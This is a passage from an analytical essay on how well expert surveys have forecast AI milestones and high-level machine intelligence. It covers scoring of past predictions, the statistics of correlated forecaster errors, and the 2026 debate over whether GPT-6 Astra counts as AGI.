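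| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not met by mid-2023, according to Alexander; chatbots now translate fluently between major languages | Probably met, near its date |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Met in 2023, according to Alexander | Fairly clear, about three years early |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | An AI-generated song topped a Billboard chart of country downloads in 2025 | Open, because that chart is far easier to top |
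| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight between two Texan cities in 2025 | Open, because one route is not the whole job |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games in 2017; a top player has played perhaps 50,000 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | The company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 problems, against 90 for the best student | Apparently met in 2025, about 25 years early |

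The Go milestone requires a machine to learn from as little practice as a person, not just to win. AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey began. Few laboratories have a reason to spend money on this kind of learning. In the later surveys, Grace and colleagues call a task "feasible" if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone could be feasible for years before anyone demonstrates it.

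The Putnam result calls for some caution because DeepSeek tested its own model on problems that were already public. But even if the true date is a few years later, the forecast of 2050 was very far off. The laundry forecast was too early. Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to fold shirts 28 years before a machine could compete with the best young mathematicians, but the mathematical milestone came first.

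Small samples explain part of these errors. The number of people who estimated a date for each milestone ranged from 24 for the computer game *StarCraft* to 52 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Thirty people estimated a date for the laundry milestone and 45 for the Putnam one. In groups this small, a few unusual answers could move the date by several years but are very unlikely to move it by 25.

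### Were the 2016 forecasts "just right"?

Alexander thought the 2016 respondents had done astonishingly well. By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no bias towards optimism or pessimism. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% confidence range. They had been nearly sure that a machine would beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and none had.

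He warned that it is "hard and subjective" to say when AI first achieved something, and his own tables illustrate this. The first lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a filmed scene from a new angle as things machines can do, while the second lists both milestones as unmet. The first table also seems to contain eight late milestones instead of six, with three met slightly after their dates and five not met.

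Some of Alexander's short descriptions make the tasks harder than they were in the survey. The survey's laundry milestone was folding as well as a median shop worker, which became "as well as the best humans" in his table. Its Atari milestone was outperforming professional game testers, but he wrote "the best human Atari players". He lists the Atari milestone as not achieved, though on the survey's wording it was arguably met in 2020, when DeepMind's program Agent57 scored above a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set.

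The forecast years in Alexander's table are a bigger problem. He says the 2016 respondents expected AI to write good school essays in 2023, which he calls "exactly right", but Grace and colleagues published 2026. For Go, he gives the middle of 2024 and they give 2034. Many of his dates fall exactly five or ten years after the survey, which suggests that he used the medians of individual answers, while the published dates come from averaged curves. The 2016 answers about writing a bestselling novel have produced three different years: 2046 in Alexander's table, 2049 in the original paper and 2059 in Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis.

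The forecasts look less accurate when judged by their published dates. Alexander counts 11 milestones as met by mid-2023, and for ten of them the published forecasts are easy to compare with his dates of achievement. Three of the ten (poker, sorting long lists of numbers, and answering simple factual questions) were met within about a year of the forecast. The other seven were met two to seven years early, including writing simple Python programs (2021, forecast for 2024), answering open-ended factual questions (2022, forecast for 2026), and the school essay.

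By contrast, machines missed the forecast date for three milestones: *Angry Birds* (2019), *StarCraft* (2022) and folding laundry (2022). *StarCraft* is debatable, because DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches made public in 2019, though they were not among the very best players. Among milestones that anyone could judge by 2023, the forecast dates were therefore too late more often than too early.

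This count is itself biased towards early achievements, because by 2023 a milestone forecast for 2030 could have counted as early but not as late. But the kinds of task involved suggest that this bias doesn't explain the whole pattern. Most of the early achievements involve writing, answering or explaining, which large language models turned out to do well. Physical work came later than expected, as did some games in which the machine has to learn from little practice or see the screen as a person does. HLMI requires all of these abilities, so errors on the separate milestones don't show whether its forecast date is too early or too late.

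### Later respondents who moved the dates back

Respondents in 2022 had six more years of evidence than the previous group, but their predictions were worse. AI Impacts asked them about the same 32 milestones in the same words, and Grace and colleagues kept every milestone on the list, whether or not they thought it had already been achieved. Alexander scored the new answers and found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than predicted and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of the milestone arriving so soon.

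AI had already reached several of the milestones that respondents to the 2022 survey predicted for later years. They expected that in 2027 a machine would be able to win the World Series of Poker, but Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, though Alexander dates that achievement to 2021.

Grace and colleagues report the same drift for 18 milestones that they could compare with the original paper. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later dates than in 2016 and only three had earlier ones. If every date were equally likely to move either way, so lopsided a result would occur less than once in a hundred times. (The true odds are somewhat better than that, because each person dated several milestones, so the answers are not independent.)

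One defence is that respondents took these for trick questions. A researcher who sees "play poker well enough to win" on a list of future achievements may assume that the surveyors mean something harder than what Pluribus did. Alexander checked this with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT was the first machine to meet. ChatGPT appeared less than four months after the 2022 survey closed, so those questions were not tricks, and the best answer would have been a few months. The respondents' median answers were between four and ten years, similar to their answers for other problems that sound hard.

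He suspects that people choose a number of years for what it conveys. They can say "five or six years" to mean "difficult, but people are making progress", whatever year it is. Forecasters have a similar joke, called Platt's Law, that advanced AI is always thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and would not have moved if they had held steady opinions and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

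This would also explain why the first survey looked so accurate. Its respondents predicted that AI would take five to ten years to do tasks of middling difficulty, and language models happened to master many of those tasks around then. The 2022 respondents predicted similar waits for similar tasks, when AI could already do them or would within months.

But a rule of thumb can't fully explain the forecasts, because respondents drastically changed their dates for some distant milestones. In Alexander's tables, the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027, publishable mathematical theorems from 2066 to 2037, and the bestselling novel from 2046 to 2032. These appear to be the same three milestones that moved earlier in Grace and colleagues' comparison. The new Putnam date was off by only about two years. Respondents had evidently noticed that language models were changing what was possible,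 and adjusted their forecasts for tasks decades away but not for those close at hand. The HLMI forecast doesn't fit the rule either, since its date moved by only one year in that time.

The survey's format may also have pushed the near dates back. The nearest date in the fixed-years format was ten years away, so respondents had no natural way to say that a machine had already reached a milestone. Suppose a respondent thinks a machine can already write the essay, but answers 95% for ten years because the examiner might be strict. If the curve fitted to her answers is an exponential, the simplest shape, it reaches 50% only after 2.3 years, even though she thinks a machine can already do the task.

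Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so these were mostly not the same people changing their minds. Publishing at a leading conference doesn't require anyone to follow the whole field, and a specialist in medical imaging may never have heard of Pluribus. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to master the tasks and the order in which it happened. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation. *Angry Birds* was again the milestone respondents expected soonest, and machines had still not mastered it when Alexander wrote.

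### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel makes shorter-term forecasts, some of which are now close to their deadlines. In April and May 2026, it forecast the year-end record for METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

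METR published its Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The result exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

The experts' answer was not unreasonable. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. They seem to have expected that trend to continue, although recent progress had been faster. Even if the record doubled only every seven months from the May result, it would pass the superforecasters' 3.5 hours within about five weeks and reach nearly seven hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it would reach about twelve hours by then. Unless progress nearly stopped after May, or METR could no longer produce comparable measurements, all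 three medians will turn out too low.

This is good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on one measure, but part of the error may come from the starting point. The 1.5 hours was the best published result, and companies often have stronger models than the ones METR has measured. Someone who took that figure as the state of the art in April would have started too low, even if they had the trend right. The three groups gave nearly the same answer, which suggests that they all started from the same published figure. Because their answers were so close, the miss doesn't show that AI experts are worse than other people at such questions.

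Metaculus has a larger record. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's likelihood from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, so they were informative about AI, but less so than about other subjects. Alexander describes the advantage on AI as about half as large, but by these figures it was about 70% as large. He notes that the AI questions may have been harder.

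Most questions on Metaculus close within a month or a year, so forecasters soon learn how they did. Respondents to the 2016 survey had to wait up to ten years to check most of their predictions, and few of them were still taking part when AI Impacts asked again. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did, which suggests that practice on other subjects does not fully make up for slow feedback on AI predictions. People who had learned to expect little change in politics or economics may have expected the same in AI, where a single announcement could double the record for task length.

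## Why a forecast date for AGI is hard to check

Alexander had 32 milestone forecasts to score, many of which came due within a few years. HLMI is a single event, and respondents' combined forecasts put it decades away. Only one date in those forecasts has passed so far. In 2016, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive.

### Scoring a 10% chance

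People who give an event a 10% chance don't expect it to happen, so the absence of HLMI neither refutes their forecast nor gives it much support. If a forecaster said 10% and a sceptic said 1%, they gave what actually happened a 90% and a 99% chance respectively, a likelihood ratio of about 0.91. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now give the sceptic's figure a 52% probability and the forecaster's 48%.

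The sceptic would become twenty times as credible as the forecaster only after about thirty independent events like this had all failed to happen. If HLMI had arrived by 2025, that single result would have made the forecaster ten times as credible as the sceptic. A missed date counts heavily only against people who were confident of it. The sceptic would now be about ten times as credible as someone who had said 90%.

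Later points on the curve will also provide only weak evidence. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, more than twenty years after the survey. If a sceptic gives it 20%, HLMI's absence in 2047 will favour the sceptic by only 1.6 to one, and its arrival by then will favour the survey by only 2.5 to one.

The exact year of arrival would be more informative if forecasters had given whole probability curves. The two imaginary researchers who filled in a questionnaire at the end of 2026 both had a median of 2046, so their medians alone could never show whose forecast was better. But she spread her forecast over decades, while he put 80% of his between 2041 and 2051. If HLMI arrives in 2044, his forecast does three times as well as hers, because he gave that year about 8% and she gave it about 2.7%. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2051, her forecast does four times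 as well as his, because she gave that outcome about 43% and he gave it 10%.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

One remedy is to judge forecasters on predictions that can be checked sooner, then trust the most accurate ones about HLMI. This works only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known evidence on how far ahead experts can forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated past trends. Grace and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt their own survey. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

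Some subjects are easier to forecast. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. But both subjects change slowly and can be forecast for many countries, while HLMI is a single case that depends on a fast-moving technology.

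Direct evidence on other long-range forecasts is scarce. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for old collections of forecasts and found few that anyone could score properly, mostly because the forecasters were vague or gave no probabilities.

Two researchers can also agree about the next three years and disagree about HLMI. Suppose both expect AI systems to handle steadily longer software tasks until 2029. One thinks the same methods will then carry over to surgery and plumbing, and the other thinks robots will need a new invention. Their forecasts through 2029 may get the same scores, so nobody could use those scores to decide which researcher to trust about 2047. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were years too late for competition mathematics and too early for laundry, and HLMI needs both kinds of ability.

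One answer is to look for near-term questions on which the two camps disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The study addressed the risk of catastrophe by 2100 rather than the date of AGI, but the difficulty was the same. Even the best questions resolving by 2030 looked likely to close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

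Short-range records can still help identify unreliable forecasters. If someone repeatedly misjudges AI progress two years ahead, we have reason to doubt her date for HLMI, though a good record would not show that her date is right.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

A survey of thousands of people may seem safer than any one person's record. Averaging does help when people make different mistakes, because a guess that is too early offsets one that is too late. It can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. The formula for the variance of an average (the square of its typical error) separates the two:

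Var(mean) = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here n is the number of respondents, σ (sigma) is the typical error of one respondent, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two respondents' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change.

The table shows the typical error of the average when each person's own error is typically 20 years.

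| Respondents | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 years | 8.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 100 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 10.1 years |
| 1,714 | 0.5 years | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |

The last row uses the number of people behind the 2023 forecast for HLMI. With a correlation of 0.25, they are no more accurate than four people whose errors are unrelated. (Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead of dates, but the same formula applies to errors in a probability.)

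Nobody knows how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. One survey round isn't enough to measure this, because a shared error shifts all the answers together without changing the spread between them. For the same reason, the confidence band around the combined forecast doesn't account for this correlation.

Forecasts that have come due suggest that the correlation between experts' errors isn't small. All nine milestones that Alexander scored as mistimed in the 2022 round arrived earlier than forecast. Each forecast combined many people's answers, so independent errors would have largely cancelled out. The researchers surveyed read the same papers and publish at the same conferences, and hardly any of them foresaw what language models would soon do.

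Grace and colleagues reply that combined predictions are often much more accurate than a random individual's. The table supports this, since averaging halves the error even with a correlation of 0.25, but beyond the first hundred respondents, extra people from the same field add almost nothing. Asking people with different knowledge, as Walsh did with roboticists, could help more, but only if they reason from different evidence. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast METR's time horizon in 2026 gave nearly the same number.

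### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Nobody can score a forecast until people agree on whether the event has happened. In September 2026, people disagreed publicly about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

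OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company did not formally claim in its launch materials that it had achieved AGI with GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Information Age reports that Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

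Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI twice in six months. In March, before Astra existed, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". He was answering Fridman's question about whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, and he added that the company need not stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after Astra's release, he declared that AGI had arrived with Astra.

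ARC Prize, the foundation whose test OpenAI cited, defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

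ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. This was consistent with what it had said when it launched the test, that a top score would not prove AGI.

Gary Marcus also thought the result impressive but not proof. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus and Brundage count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). After Huang's announcement, Marcus said that Astra succeeded at one or two of the ten and that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies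 the waters", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

More tests of Astra would not settle whether it counts as AGI, because the parties disagree about which tests matter. The choice of tests has a large effect on forecasters' scores. Suppose one person gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. If Astra counts, the first person does ten times as well as the second. If it doesn't, and no other system qualifies by then, the second does very slightly better.

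### Why HLMI is harder still to observe

HLMI has a stricter definition than AGI, and Astra doesn't meet it, since a model that works through a computer can't wire a house. But the stricter definition also makes arrival harder to confirm, because no list of successes can prove that machines can do "every task", while a single failure disproves it. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and sceptics could keep making such claims for a long time.

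Even a fixed list of tasks would be hard to check. The US government's database of occupations describes roughly 19,000 tasks. If an examiner tested a machine that could do all of them, and each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly failing it, the machine would appear unable to do about 19.

A forecast date is also hard to check because survey respondents are told to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Observers can count how many companies use AI, but they can't see what a laboratory could have built and didn't. Employment figures won't show when machines became able to do people's jobs, because people might keep those jobs for years afterward or lose them in a recession.

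"More cheaply" must also be defined. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity needed to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. Pay is the natural comparison for "human workers", but it varies between countries, so a machine may be cheaper than an electrician in Zurich and more expensive than one in Dhaka.

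Forecasters can replace the vague event with a list of tests, as Metaculus does, or with a vote, as the LEAP panel does. This gives a clear result, but for a somewhat different event. A better reply to the vagueness is that the exact year often doesn't matter. If people argue from 2058 to 2063 about whether HLMI has arrived, they can still tell that a forecast of 2060 was closer than one of 2030. This works for disputes that last a few years, but not if some people date the event to 2026 and others to 2070.

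### Forecasts that depend on undisturbed science

Grace and colleagues' HLMI forecast applies only if "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If such a disruption occurs, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition has not been met.

Events in 2026 suggest how hard it may be to check a forecast date for AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach a critical level. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company later abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research.

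Neither of those delays would void the forecast. HLMI concerns what machines could do, so a model that a company keeps in its laboratory counts too. A pause in training would slow the research itself, but a few weeks at one company is trivial in a forecast that covers decades. A worldwide ban lasting ten years would surely be a major disruption. The survey's wording leaves cases in between unresolved, such as a licensing law that delays every large training run by a year. One could even argue that such a law disrupts only AI companies and leaves "human scientific activity" intact.

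If regulation stopped all AI research for two years and research then resumed at its old pace, a fair judge would move the forecast date from 2047 to 2049 and score the forecast as before. Partial slowdowns are harder to adjust for, because the judge must estimate how fast progress would have been without them.

Before looking at the result, judges should also decide whether the condition was met. Otherwise, if HLMI hasn't arrived by 2047, the forecast's defenders will be tempted to call some regulation a major disruption, even though nobody would want to discard a successful forecast because of the same regulation.

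Even with fair judges, another bias would remain. Governments and companies are more likely to halt AI research when it is advancing fast, as OpenAI's reason for slowing Astra's release suggests. Slow progress may therefore be overrepresented among the futures in which nobody intervenes. If we scored the forecast only in those futures, it would look too early, even if respondents had judged the underlying pace correctly.

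The FAOL question had no such condition, so it could be scored without deciding whether a disruption had occurred. But its combined forecast doesn't reach a 50% probability until 2116.

### When a forecast changes the date

Forecasts of AGI can also affect when it arrives. Investors who believe an early date may pay for more computing power and bring AGI closer, while a government that believes the same date may restrict research and delay it. If restrictions delayed AGI from 2040 to 2060, a forecast of 2040 would look twenty years too early, even though it would have been right without them.

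Statements about AGI can be worth money. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and Fortune reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare it. A forecast can also become a plan, as happened with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chipmakers used it for decades to set targets for themselves and their suppliers, which was part of the reason the trend was so regular.

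The effect of the surveys is harder to trace. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, so many people heard its forecast dates, but that doesn't show that anyone invested or legislated because of them. Working chatbots probably influenced investment far more than any survey did.

Forecasters can in principle account for how people react to their forecasts. In a 1954 paper on election polls, Herbert Simon showed that a published prediction can come true even when voters respond to it.

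Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would arrive in 2050 if everyone expected it in 2070, and that for each year the published forecast is earlier than 2070, extra investment brings AGI forward by three months. If a forecaster ignores this effect and predicts 2050, AGI arrives in 2045. A forecaster who accounts for it predicts 2043 and is right, but she has to know how strongly investors and governments will respond to her forecast, which is hardly easier to predict than the technology. ESPAI respondents were not asked to make this adjustment.

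### The case for asking anyway

In their 2017 paper on the first survey, Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress. They answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in many technologies, including computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, has been "impressively regular". They found similar trends in how well programs solve logic problems, play games and recognise images. Experts who know these trends could use them in their predictions.

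J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) tested a simple trend model on the past costs of 53 technologies. The model could also be used to estimate the size of its errors, which grew with the length of the forecast. Being able to estimate errors this way is an advantage over political forecasting, where there is often no trend to extend.

Extrapolating a trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach. An engineer can estimate when solar power will become cheaper than coal because both have a price per unit of electricity. Nobody knows how much computing power, or what score on which test, corresponds to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Regular trends therefore support forecasts of the next few years of AI progress better than they support a date for high-level machine intelligence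 (HLMI).

In AI Impacts' answers to critics, Katja Grace argues that a government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing what the technology will do. She accepts that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. Where they don't, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses.

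A figure like 2047 looks more exact than the hunch it replaces, so officials may trust it too much. Grace regards the survey answers as rough estimates and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a government would set up an institute to test AI systems if HLMI had at least a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast was 20% by 2031, so the government should set up the institute unless that forecast is more than four times too high. A pension fund that needs to know whether most paid work will last until 2045 or 2075 can't rely on the same forecast, because an error of thirty years is well within what the survey's results allow.
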